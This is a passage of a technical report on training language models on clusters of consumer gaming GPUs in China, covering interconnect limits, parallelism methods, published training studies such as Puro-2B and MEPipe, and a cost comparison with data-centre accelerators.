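Too little memory makes the slow links a much bigger problem, because the example model fits on the cards only if they split the parameters too. Under ZeRO-3, each card has to collect the missing seven-eighths of the parameters for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Together these transfers add 24.5 GB, and the card must repeat them for every small portion of text that fits in its memory. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DeepSpeed spent about 70% of its training time on communication on gaming-card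 servers.

### Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism

Developers have three main ways to divide training between GPUs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes all three and gives formulas for how much data the GPUs must exchange.

In data parallelism, every card runs the whole model on its own share of the text, as in the gradient example above. ZeRO is a version of this that saves memory.

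In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the card with the next ones. Eight cards would hold four layers each. The cards exchange little data, but the later ones are idle until the first results reach them, and the early ones are idle at the end of each step. To reduce this idle time, developers split the text into small portions called microbatches. With *p* cards and *m* microbatches, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the time spent on useful work. For eight cards, that is 88% with eight microbatches and 1.4% with 512.

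The formula assumes that every card does the same amount of work, but the final stage of a language model, which scores every word in its vocabulary, can take as long as several ordinary layers. When Luo, Cui and colleagues split Puro-2B across four cards, they gave nine layers to each of the first three and one to the last. According to Luo, Gao and colleagues, idle time can reach 30% in an eight-billion-parameter model.

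In tensor parallelism, the cards split the matrices inside each layer, so each card does an eighth of every multiplication. The cards must then combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 32 layers therefore needs 128 exchanges for every microbatch.

The next table compares the three methods on a step of about one million tokens, split into microbatches of 2,048. The eight RTX 4090s would spend about 67 seconds on the calculations with each method.

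| Method | Data each card sends per step | Minimum time over PCIe 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 17 GB | 0.5 s |
| Data parallelism, if the model fitted on each card | 24.5 GB | 0.8 s |
| Data parallelism with ZeRO-3 | At least 1,580 GB | 49 s |
| Tensor parallelism | 1,920 GB | 60 s |

Slow links affect tensor parallelism most. It moves the most data, and processing more text per step does not help, because the traffic grows with the amount of text. The delay is also hard to hide, because a card usually needs the combined result before it can continue. With ZeRO-3, by contrast, a card can fetch the parameters for the next layer while it works on the current one.

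On A800s, the same traffic would take about 10 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of calculation. This is why tensor parallelism is common inside data-centre servers. Narayanan and colleagues advise against using it between servers, where even their A100s had only about 25 GB per second of bandwidth each. An RTX 4090's link to its neighbour in the same server is barely faster.

### NVLink and direct transfers

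The RTX 3090's NVLink connector is of limited help because it joins only two cards. It carries up to 56.25 GB per second each way, according to HWCooling's *GA102 and GA104 chips specifications, the first two Ampere units*, but in a server with eight RTX 3090s, data moving between the four linked pairs still has to use PCIe. Zhang and colleagues found that NVLink made training on eight RTX 3090s about 10% faster.

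The RTX 4090 has only PCIe, and NVIDIA's driver does not let gaming cards make full use of it.

Without direct transfers between cards, called peer-to-peer transfers, data has to pass through the server's main memory. Early owners of paired RTX 4090s found that NVIDIA's driver reported peer-to-peer support, but programs using it failed or produced corrupted data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms GeForce cards lack P2P support*.

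An NVIDIA representative wrote in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* that the RTX 4090 does not support peer-to-peer transfer and that future drivers would report this correctly. According to a reply in another thread on the forums, *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, the RTX 50 series does not support it either, but workstation and data-centre cards do. NVIDIA therefore fixed the bug that Zhang and colleagues worked around, the false report of support, but did not add the feature.

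Training still works without it. After one driver update, a user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums reported that two RTX 4090s could train together, but expected poor scaling beyond two.

The hardware itself can make direct transfers. Luo, Cui and colleagues enabled them on RTX 5090s by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver and changing some server settings. Their measurements show how much the restriction costs:

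| | Ordinary driver | Modified driver |
|---|---|---|
| Between two cards, one way | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Between two cards, both ways together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay before a transfer starts | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| Effective speed when eight cards combine data | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |

The 0.77 seconds calculated above is a best case. At 14.75 GB per second, exchanging the gradients of the seven-billion-parameter model would take 1.7 seconds. The RTX 4090 would probably take even longer with the ordinary driver, because its PCIe connection is half as fast as the RTX 5090's.

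NVIDIA does not support the modification, and Luo, Cui and colleagues warn that on some cheaper servers, heavy direct traffic between cards can be slower than going through main memory. Speed also depends on the server's layout. Their machines had two processors with four cards attached to each, and the four cards on one processor could combine data at 46 GB per second, much faster than all eight could.

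### Why 32-bit sums halve the speed

Training normally needs 32-bit totals because a standard 16-bit number has only 11 significant binary digits, which is too few for a long sum. Just above 2,048, for example, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A single result in Llama 2 7B can be the sum of 4,096 or more products, and if each product were 1, a 16-bit total would stop at 2,048.

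NVIDIA lists the RTX 4090 at 330 trillion operations per second when the card keeps running totals in 16 bits, and at half that speed, 165 trillion, when it keeps them in 32 bits. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training, NVIDIA lists only the slower speed.

The RTX 4090's halved speed must be a product decision rather than a limit of the chip, as it is with the RTX 3090. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same chip design, reaches 364 trillion with either kind of total, according to NVIDIA. The L40 has that design and as many Tensor Cores as the RTX 6000 Ada, but its speed is similar to the RTX 4090's, so NVIDIA seems to have made the same decision for the L40. Luo, Cui and colleagues describe the equivalent limit on the RTX 5090 as artificial.

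Without the limit, the 67 seconds of calculation in the example would fall to about 33. The whole step would not get twice as fast, though, because the cards would still take just as long to exchange data.

### Do gaming cards lack the precision for language models?

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that gaming cards are worse at the high-precision calculations needed to train some language models on large amounts of data. China Economic Review and Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories repurposing Nvidia gaming chips for AI to bypass sanctions* repeated the claim.

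Gaming cards are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for some physical simulations but language models don't need. Developers usually train language models with 16-bit multiplication and 32-bit totals, and the RTX 4090 supports both. Using 32-bit rather than 16-bit totals halves the card's speed but doesn't reduce its accuracy. A larger dataset mainly makes the run longer and doesn't require more precise numbers.

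The trend has been towards lower precision. Luo, Cui and colleagues did 72% of the arithmetic for Puro-2B with 8-bit inputs, and in their tests the model's predictions were only very slightly worse than with 16-bit training. They also point out that when data-centre chips of the H100's generation run in 8-bit mode, their nominally 32-bit totals have only about 22 bits of effective precision.

The claim is therefore wrong about what the cards can calculate but partly right about their speed. The Financial Times had a better case for its other objection, that slow connections make it hard to compensate by adding more cards.

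### The 2023 comparison with the A800

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested servers with eight A800s, eight RTX 4090s or eight RTX 3090s. The A800 was the accelerator that Chinese companies could still buy legally until that autumn. The table gives the researchers' corrected figures for how many tokens per second each server processed while training Llama 2 7B. In the first three rows, each card received just one sequence of 350 tokens at a time.

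| | A800 | RTX 4090 | RTX 3090 with NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on every card | 7,488 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| ZeRO-3 | 5,491 | 129 | 91 |
| ZeRO-3 with offloading | 272 | 64 | 49 |
| Fastest run with larger batches | 27,937 | 3,595 | 1,455 |
| Fastest run with 4-bit quantisation | 27,902 | 14,787 | 10,790 |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the A800 server's lead over the gaming cards varied widely with the settings. When each server used the batch size that suited it best, the A800s were about eight times as fast as the RTX 4090s and 19 times as fast as the RTX 3090s. At the smallest batch size, the fastest A800 run was about 50 times as fast as the fastest RTX 4090 run. With offloading on both servers, the gap was only four to six times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the A800 server was over 50 times as fast in every case except quantisation, which stores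 parameters in fewer bits, but that is broader than their own table supports.

An eightfold gap is still more than peak speed explains, since an A800's peak is less than twice the RTX 4090's. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that a training run uses. In their best runs without quantisation, the A800s reached an MFU of a little under 50%, and both kinds of gaming card about 11%.

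Quantisation narrowed the gap to a factor of two, but the researchers warned that it might prevent the model from learning properly, so it is not a fair substitute for ordinary training.

The effect of the links between cards is clearest in the fine-tuning results. With LoRA, the RTX 4090 server processed 4,119 tokens per second when each card kept all the parameters, but only 225 when the cards had to fetch parameters from each other. This was an eighteenfold slowdown, compared with five and a half times for the A800s.

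The slowest results probably reflect the software as much as the cards. At 129 tokens per second, a step with 2,800 tokens took about 22 seconds. Each card had to move roughly 37 GB, which PCIe 4 could carry in 1.2 seconds. Passing all the data through main memory would explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Newer software has closed much of the gap.

In the inference tests, the RTX 3090 server usually answered faster than the RTX 4090 server, although its chips have less than half the peak speed. The researchers suspected this was because they had switched off direct transfers on the RTX 4090s.

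### From eight cards to thousands

NVIDIA told the Financial Times that taking gaming cards apart "is not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI", according to AI Business. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the data center chips that buyers would otherwise use. Its claim is too broad for a cluster of a few servers, but there are good reasons to take it seriously for thousands of cards.

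One cause is that communication takes up a growing share of each step as cards are added. Zhang and colleagues found that going from one card to eight lost almost none of the ideal speed on A800s and about 9% on RTX 4090s. They used a quantised model, which is an easy case. When Luo, Cui and colleagues went from 24 RTX 5090s to 96, the speed of each card fell from 238 trillion operations per second to 192 trillion, so four times as many cards gave them 3.2 times the speed.

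Each step used about 6.3 million tokens in both cases, so each of the 96 cards had only a quarter as much text to process between exchanges. Splitting the same step across 3,072 cards would leave each with just 2,048 tokens. For the seven-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s, exchanging gradients would then take almost as long as the calculations, even over a network as fast as PCIe. A developer can give each card more work by using more text per step, but beyond a certain point the model learns less from each token.

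A fast network can limit this slowdown. Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak speed, a higher share than they got with a small model on 32. But each of their servers had eight 200-gigabit-per-second network cards for training traffic, and the system had 850 switches. The servers at Tsinghua each had a quarter of that bandwidth, 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's driver also stops gaming cards from exchanging data directly with a network card, although Luo, Cui and colleagues found a way around that too.

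Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. All the cards have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one broken card stops the whole run, and the operator has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each card caused one interruption every five years, a figure chosen only for illustration, eight cards would interrupt a run about every seven and a half months, and 4,000 cards would do so about every 11 hours. There seem to be no published failure rates for large clusters of rebuilt cards, which may be less reliable than new ones. A card that overheats and slows down also slows the whole run, because all the others have to wait for it.

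Memory errors are harder to notice than crashes. NVIDIA lists error-correcting memory in its specifications for the L40 but does not mention it for the RTX 4090. Without correction, a single flipped bit can turn 0.01 in the bfloat16 format into about 3 × 10³⁶, and the exchange of gradients can then spread the error to every card. Many flipped bits do no harm, and an error this large is at least easy to spot. But 4,000 cards have 500 times as much memory as eight, and so 500 times as many chances for a memory error.

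Finally, a large cluster needs a lot of electricity. Eight RTX 4090s draw up to 3.6 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply. A cluster of 4,000 would draw up to 1.8 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. About 670 H100s would have the same combined peak speed and need about a quarter as much power.

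## What models have been trained on such clusters?

Chinese researchers have pre-trained at least one complete language model, the two-billion-parameter Puro-2B, on gaming cards. Other Chinese teams have used RTX 4090s to run pre-training on models with up to 34 billion parameters and fine-tuning on models with up to 235 billion, but only long enough to measure speed or compare methods. These tests produced no finished models of that size.

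### Puro-2B on RTX 5090s

Luo, Cui and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released Puro-2B in August 2026. They said that policy and cost had kept them from using NVIDIA's newer data-centre accelerators, such as the GB200. The policy is presumably the US export controls, although those also cover the RTX 5090.

The team started from random parameters, so this was pre-training and not the fine-tuning of someone else's model. They borrowed the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and changed how it stores its vocabulary, which brought the total to about two billion parameters. Training had two phases, and the team ran the second phase in a cheaper and a more expensive version:

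| | RTX 5090s | Tokens | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 439 billion | 10.4 days | $1,840 |
| Phase 2, cheaper version | 96 | 480 billion | 3.6 days | $2,530 |
| Phase 2, best version | 96 | 960 billion | 7.2 days | $5,050 |

Both versions share phase 1, so the cheaper model cost about $4,400 in total and the best one about $6,900. The "within $5090" in the paper's title is true only of the cheaper model. Both totals cover only the cards' time in a single successful run, not data preparation, trial runs, failed runs, networking or staff. Yanfu Investments, a Chinese investment firm, provided computing resources that let the team expand to 96 cards.

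A model this small suits gaming cards. In phase 1, the team split each copy of the model between two cards and trained 12 copies on different text. In phase 2, they used 24 copies, with four cards per copy. They avoided tensor parallelism because the cards' links are slow. With their workaround for direct transfers between the cards and the network hardware, 24 cards could combine data at 19.9 GB per second, up from 8.9.

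Much of the saving came from methods that would also work on many data-centre chips. In a test on a slightly smaller model, 8-bit arithmetic made training 36% faster with almost no loss of quality. The MuonH optimiser, which rescales each parameter matrix to its original size after every update, needed an estimated 16% less computing to reach the same quality. The team also kept the better-rated text for late in phase 2 and averaged six late copies of the model, which together raised its average test score from 56.0 to 57.8.

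### What the 73% MFU means

The team reports a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 73%, compared with the 11% that Zhang and colleagues' results imply for RTX 4090s in 2023. Part of the difference comes from using different definitions of peak speed.

Puro-2B's training mixed two number formats. About 72% of the operations used 8-bit inputs, for which the RTX 5090 has a peak of 419 trillion operations per second. The other 28% used 16-bit inputs, for which the peak is 209.5 trillion. Luo, Cui and colleagues combined the two according to how long each share would take at full speed:

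1 ÷ (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) ≈ 327 trillion operations per second

In phase 1, each card typically ran at 238 trillion operations per second, or 73% of the combined peak. The same speed is 57% of the 8-bit peak and 114% of the 16-bit peak. The combined peak is a reasonable baseline, but the 73% is not directly comparable with an MFU for ordinary 16-bit training.

The 73% also applies only to the 24-card cluster. The cluster of 96 slower cards had an MFU of 59% by the same definition, and it processed more than two-thirds of the best model's tokens.

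### How good is the model?

Luo, Cui and colleagues tested Puro-2B and other small models on 15 benchmarks with the same software. The table gives average scores in per cent. The last column weights all 15 benchmarks equally.

| | Maths and code (4 tests) | Reasoning and knowledge (11 tests) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper version | 38.6 | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best version | 43.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
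| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.3 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 | 67.8 | 65.3 |

The cheaper Puro-2B scores only 0.4 points more overall than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, released in 2024, and is behind in maths and code, so the two are about equal. The best Puro-2B is ahead of Qwen2-1.5B in both groups of tests, but it scores 7.5 points less than Qwen3-1.7B, which has nearly the same network design. That difference must come mainly from how Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B and on what data.

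The scores may slightly overstate Puro-2B's ability. The team did not check its whole training set for benchmark questions, and acknowledged that such questions in the late-stage text might explain part of the gain from reordering the data. They published the model, its training code and its data recipe, so other researchers can investigate this.

YuLan-Mini, by contrast, was trained on 48 A800 data-centre accelerators. Training its 2.4 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took almost the same number of operations as training Puro-2B, and its average score is one point higher. At this size, then, a cluster of gaming cards can train a model comparable to one trained on a modest cluster of A800s.

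The Tsinghua team also fine-tuned Puro-2B on extra maths and code examples, using the same kind of card. After fine-tuning, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 60% to 76%.

### RoundPipe: sharing a large model among eight cards

Puro-2B's parameters and training records fit in the memory of a few cards. RoundPipe, by a different Tsinghua team, is for models much too large for that. Luo, Gao and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning and tested it on one server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 GB of main memory.

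In ordinary pipeline parallelism, each card keeps the same layers for the whole run. If one card has more work than the others, they have to wait for it. RoundPipe lets any card process any part of the model:

1. The server's main memory holds all the parameters, gradients and optimiser records. Each card holds only the layers it is working on.
2. During the first few training steps, the software times every layer. It then groups neighbouring layers into stages that take about equally long. A forward stage typically has three layers and a backward stage only one, because the backward pass takes about three times as long when the card also has to recalculate intermediate results.
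3. The software puts the stages in a single queue, with the forward stages first, and deals them out to the cards in turn. With eight cards, the first card gets stages 1, 9, 17 and so on.
4. Each card loads its stage and processes a group of at least eight microbatches, one after another. It sends each result back to main memory, where the card with the next stage collects it.
5. When the last backward stage has gone out, the next group of microbatches starts on whichever card is next in turn. The cards do not have to finish together before new work begins.
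6. Once a training step has produced all its gradients, the CPU updates the parameters while the cards begin the next step. The cards therefore work with parameters that are one update out of date.

All this moves a lot of data over PCIe. To prevent delays, the software sends parameters in small pieces between the more urgent transfers of intermediate results. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this made training up to 34% faster than loading each stage only when a card needed it. Luo, Gao and colleagues also simulated the schedule and found that the cards would be idle less than 4.5% of the time.

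In full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the fastest existing software on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It was only 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast when the cards waited for each parameter update, so much of the gain depends on using slightly old parameters. Earlier studies found that a delay of one update does no harm, but the RoundPipe speeds are averages over just ten training steps, too few to test this.

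The largest model was Qwen3-235B, which the team fine-tuned with LoRA, leaving the original 235 billion parameters unchanged. RoundPipe was the only system they tested that could do this on 24 GB cards, and it could handle a text of 31,000 tokens. This is impressive for a server with 192 GB of graphics memory, but pre-training a model of that size would be far more demanding.

On all five models, the RTX 4090 server was at least 76% as fast as eight A800s running the best existing software. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found an eightfold gap between similar servers at their best settings. The tests used different models, so they are not directly comparable, but better software has made RTX 4090s far more useful. RoundPipe also sped up the A800 server by as much as 47%, so for some models the gap is wider when both servers use it.

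RoundPipe has its own hardware requirement, a large main memory. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model took at least 650 GB.

One server would also be far too slow to pre-train that model. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 640 billion tokens here. Even at peak speed, eight RTX 4090s would need about three years to process them. Fine-tuning uses far less text, so a single server can be enough.

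### Block coordinate descent: training a third of the model at a time

Another way to save memory is to train only part of the model at a time, a method called block coordinate descent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to pre-training on RTX 4090s in *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*. The researchers, from North University of China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xidian University, had four servers with eight RTX 4090s each, one server of A100s and one of A800s.

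They divided each model into three blocks of neighbouring layers and trained one block at a time, keeping the other two frozen. When a block stopped improving, they moved on to the next, cycling through the blocks repeatedly. A frozen block still has to process the text, but it needs no gradients or optimiser state.

The researchers stored all numbers in 32 bits, so each parameter takes 4 bytes and its gradient and optimiser records take another 12. If only a third of the parameters need those extra 12 bytes, the average falls from 16 bytes to 8. A seven-billion-parameter model would need 56 GB instead of 112 GB, not counting activations, so three RTX 4090s could hold it instead of five. Measured peak memory fell by more than 45%.

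If the frozen layers are at the start of the model, their output for a given text does not change. The cards can therefore also save work by running the whole dataset through those layers once and training the next block on the stored results.

The drawback is that the method needs more passes through the data than ordinary training. With the widely used Adam optimiser, it needed 1.39 times as many on average and 2.89 times as many in the worst case.

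### The claimed fall to 2.6% of the usual cost

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues say that the method lowers the cost of training a seven-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s "to approximately 2.6%" of the usual figure. That would be a nearly fortyfold saving, but their own results do not support it:

| Run on RTX 4090s | Ordinary training | Block coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-billion-parameter Llama model | $3.37 (8 cards, 1.45 hours) | $3.29 (4 cards, 2.84 hours) |
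| Two-billion-parameter GPT-2 model | $6.08 (3 cards, 6.99 hours) | $7.30 (2 cards, 12.57 hours) |

The cost of the larger model fell by about 2.4%, not to 2.6%. The smaller model became 20% more expensive.

The abstract probably gives the percentage by which costs fell as the percentage they fell to. It also says that costs on A100s and A800s fell to about 33%, but the five relevant runs show an average saving of 33%, so costs fell to 67%. Similarly, for a 20-billion-parameter model, the text gives the cost as 28.2% of the usual figure, but the table gives 28.2% as the saving.

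The main benefit on RTX 4090s was that half as many cards could train the seven-billion-parameter model, in about twice the time. This helps a laboratory with only four cards, but the total cost barely changes.

The baseline is also weaker than normal practice because it uses 32 bits. Developers usually train in 16 bits, at which an RTX 4090 can perform twice as many operations per second. Testing in 32 bits also makes the RTX 4090 look better against the A100 than it would in a normal training run. Ordinary training of the same Llama model took about three times as many card-hours on A100s as on RTX 4090s, although the A100 has nearly twice the RTX 4090's peak speed at 16 bits. This is probably because the A100 can perform only 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, compared with the RTX 4090's 82.6 trillion.

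The runs were also tiny. In 1.45 hours at peak 32-bit speed, eight RTX 4090s could train a seven-billion-parameter model on at most about 80 million tokens. That is roughly one token for every 85 parameters, whereas Puro-2B was trained on 700 tokens per parameter. The two training methods produced models of similar quality, but both models were far from fully trained, and a method that matches another early in training may fall behind later.

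Liu and colleagues timed individual training steps for models with up to 23 billion parameters on as many as 32 RTX 4090s. They projected the full costs for the larger models by multiplying the step times by 1.39 or 2.89, figures taken from much smaller experiments.

### MEPipe: 64 RTX 4090s

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on pre-training larger models with RTX 4090s. The team was from Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, a Beijing language-model developer that sponsored the computing. They used 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers, joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second network, to run versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

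MEPipe is a form of pipeline parallelism that needs less memory for activations. Normally, the cards at the front of the pipeline process several whole texts before the first results come back, and they must store the activations for all of them. MEPipe cuts each text of 4,096 tokens into slices, which go through the pipeline separately. A language model processes text from left to right, so a slice needs information from earlier slices but not later ones.

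The cards can then begin the backward pass sooner and free memory as each slice is done. With four slices per text, peak activation memory falls by more than 70%. The cards also delay calculating the gradients of their own parameters, which no other card is waiting for, until they would otherwise be idle. This made training about 9% faster.

MEPipe trained the 13-billion-parameter model 1.36 times as fast as the best of the other pipeline methods. The team then compared its cluster with 32 A100s, which had NVLink and a network eight times as fast. The table gives the time for one training step of about 524,000 tokens.

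| Model | 64 RTX 4090s | 32 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 13 billion parameters | 5.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 34 billion parameters | 17.0 s | 16.2 s |

Two RTX 4090s therefore did about as much work as one A100. That is almost exactly what would be expected from their peak speeds, so the slow links and small memory slowed the cards very little in these tests.

Sun and colleagues report an MFU of 35% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but measured against the correct peak it was 70%, close to Puro-2B's 73% and to the 71% that the A100s reached. They divided their speed of 116 trillion operations per second by 330 trillion, the RTX 4090's peak with 16-bit totals. They used 32-bit totals, for which the peak is 165 trillion.

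Each test lasted 100 training steps, and the team averaged the speed over the last ten. At that speed, the 64 cards would need about 34 days to train the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The 34-billion-parameter model would take over eight months on the same basis. A university or small company could easily afford the first run, but both durations are projections from tests that took minutes.

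The team also tried to imitate clusters of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 cards by giving their 64 cards less text per step, so that each card had as little work as it would in the larger cluster. MEPipe's advantage grew to as much as 1.68 times. This is a sensible test of the scheduling method, but it leaves out hardware failures and the network traffic between thousands of cards. Sun and colleagues estimated that failures would waste less than 5% of the time on a thousand RTX 4090s, but they based this on a failure rate for A100s of about one every 12 hours, and rebuilt gaming cards could fail more often.

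### Training across several sites

Many small owners in China hold gaming cards, so a developer might want to combine cards in different places. *JEEVES* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extend pipeline parallelism across data centres by scheduling calculations around the slow transfers between them. In simulations with a 175-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the time per training step by up to 43%. The simulations do not establish that scattered workshops could train such a model.

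A rough calculation suggests that two sites could train a smaller model together. If a developer split the seven-billion-parameter Llama model between two sites and used steps of about one million tokens, each site would have to send the other about 8.6 GB per step, which would take seven seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Eight RTX 4090s would need about 67 seconds for each step's calculations, so the line would be fast enough. Eighty cards would finish them in under seven seconds, and the line would then limit the gain from adding more cards.

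A developer could also mix different cards in one pipeline by giving the slower ones fewer layers. The four Chinese projects did not test this, because each run used only one model of card.

### Which sizes have researchers actually shown?

| Project | Hardware | Finished model | Short tests | Projected or imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 24 to 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion parameters, pre-trained on 1.4 trillion tokens | – | – |
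| RoundPipe | 8 RTX 4090s | – | Full fine-tuning up to 32 billion parameters; LoRA at 235 billion | Use on several servers |
| Block coordinate descent | Up to 32 RTX 4090s | – | Pre-training at 7 billion parameters for under three hours; single steps up to 23 billion | Full training costs at 10 and 20 billion |
| MEPipe | 64 RTX 4090s | – | Pre-training steps at 7 to 34 billion parameters | Clusters of 512 to 2,048 cards |

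None of these projects documents a commercial Chinese model trained on RTX 3090s or RTX 4090s. The closest case is Zhipu AI's support for MEPipe, which suggests that a leading Chinese developer was interested in training on the RTX 4090 but does not show that the company trained its own products on the card. Companies have less reason than universities to publish these details, particularly about hardware under US export controls, so such models could exist without any public record.

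### How far is this from frontier training?

Puro-2B is the largest of these runs by number of operations. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took:

6 × 2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations

Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 150 times as many.

Leading developers seldom publish how much computing their newest models took, so a comparison with 2026 models has to start from the size of the developers' clusters. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the typical minimum according to NVIDIA's spokesman, could do all of Puro-2B's training in under six minutes. In three months at that speed, it would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 23,000 times as many as Puro-2B took.

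The 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua would need about 660 years for a run of that size. Finishing it in three months would take roughly 260,000 cards, even if each ran as fast as in the 96-card cluster. A real frontier cluster probably has newer, faster chips than the H100, which would widen the gap further.

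## When is a gaming-card cluster cheaper than data-centre hardware?

At December 2026 prices, a well-run cluster of RTX 4090s could pre-train a 13-billion-parameter model for roughly 60% of what H100s would cost, if the owner buys the cards and keeps them busy. A customer who rents the RTX 4090s would pay between half the H100 price and slightly more than the H100 price. The advantage disappears if the software leaves the cards waiting for data.

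### Card prices since 2024

The RTX 4090's price in China jumped in October 2023 and has swung widely since. The table's 2026 prices come from TMTPost, which interviewed traders in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market. The 2025 price comes from Tom's Hardware, and the H100's black-market price is from MIT Technology Review (2025). Dollar figures for 2026 use an exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

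| Date | Card | Price in China |
|---|---|---|
| About early 2024 | H100, black market | Up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) |
| April 2025 | RTX 4090D with 48 GB | 20,000–40,000 yuan ($2,735–5,470) |
| June 2026 | RTX 4090, blower | Up to 27,000 yuan ($4,000) |
| June 2026 | RTX 5090, blower | About 35,000 yuan ($5,100) |
| Late October 2026 | RTX 5090 | 51,000–55,000 yuan ($7,500–8,100) |
| Early December 2026 | RTX 4090, blower | 14,000 yuan ($2,100) |
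| Early December 2026 | RTX 5090, blower | 29,000 yuan ($4,300) |

The October peak followed a rumour that NVIDIA was stopping production. According to TMTPost, the price of the RTX 5090 rose from about 30,000 yuan over half a month, as people planning rental clusters asked for 10 or 32 machines at a time. Prices began to fall on 28 October because the customers who would rent the cards refused to pay more.

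There seems to be no comparable series of Chinese prices for the RTX 3090.

### Hourly rents

Rents for gaming cards have moved much less. Liu and colleagues collected the 2025 rents below from Chinese providers. The August 2026 figures come from Huxiu, and TMTPost gave the same ranges for gaming cards in December. The financial news item *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (CFi, 2026) gives monthly H100 rents for the region around Beijing. The H100 and H200 rents are for whole servers, converted here to hourly rents per card assuming eight cards per server and 730 hours a month.

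| Date | Gaming cards, per card-hour | Data-centre accelerators, per card-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | RTX 4090: $0.19–0.50 | A800: $0.69–1.25; A100: $1.12–2.25 |
| June 2026 | – | H100: 11 yuan ($1.64) |
| August 2026 | RTX 4090: 2–4 yuan ($0.29–0.59); RTX 5090: 3.5–5 yuan ($0.51–0.74) | H200: up to 18 yuan ($2.64) |
| November 2026 | – | H100: 16 yuan ($2.42) |
| December 2026 | RTX 4090: 2–4 yuan; RTX 5090: 3.5–5 yuan | – |

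Clore.ai's *GPU 价格* (2026) lists the RTX 3090 at $0.15 to $0.25 an hour in February 2026, but these prices are from a single online marketplace that is not specifically Chinese.

Between June and November 2026, the rent for an H100 rose by almost half and the price of an RTX 4090 fell by almost half, which made gaming cards a considerably better bargain.

### Does an RTX 4090 rent for a quarter of the A100's price?

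Liu and colleagues say that an RTX 4090 is cheaper to rent than an A100, and the rents they used support this. The Chinese provider Wuwen Xingqiong charged $0.29 an hour for an RTX 4090 and $1.20 for an A100. At the three other providers that listed both cards, the A100 cost 4.5 to 6.3 times as much as the RTX 4090.

However, the same provider offered the A800, which has the same peak speed as the A100, for only $0.69. The RTX 4090 costs about two-fifths as much as an A800 and has a little over half its peak speed, so most of the apparent saving disappears.

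The table estimates the cost of whole training runs at 20 tokens per parameter. It multiplies the step times that Sun and colleagues measured for MEPipe, on 64 RTX 4090s and 32 A100s, by Wuwen Xingqiong's rents. The estimates assume that an A800 is as fast as an A100.

| Model | RTX 4090s | A800s | A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | $4,400 | $5,200 | $9,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | $15,100 | $18,600 | $32,300 |
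| 34 billion parameters | $114,000 | $129,000 | $224,000 |

The RTX 4090s cost about half as much as the A100s but only 12% to 19% less than the A800s. The cost ratio varies little across the three model sizes because MEPipe kept the cards busy at all of them.

### The hardware costs in *Puro-2B*

Luo, Cui and colleagues compared several chips by peak computing per dollar. In 16-bit arithmetic, they put the RTX 5090 at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, the H200 at 0.89 × 10¹⁸ and the A100 at 0.63 × 10¹⁸. On those figures, the RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much peak computing per dollar as the H200.

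The three prices mix commercial rents with an estimated cost of ownership. The team took the rents for the H200 and A100, $4.00 and $1.79 an hour, from a public platform on 16 August 2026. They estimated $0.31 an hour for the RTX 5090 by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years. A commercial rent also has to cover idle time and the owner's profit.

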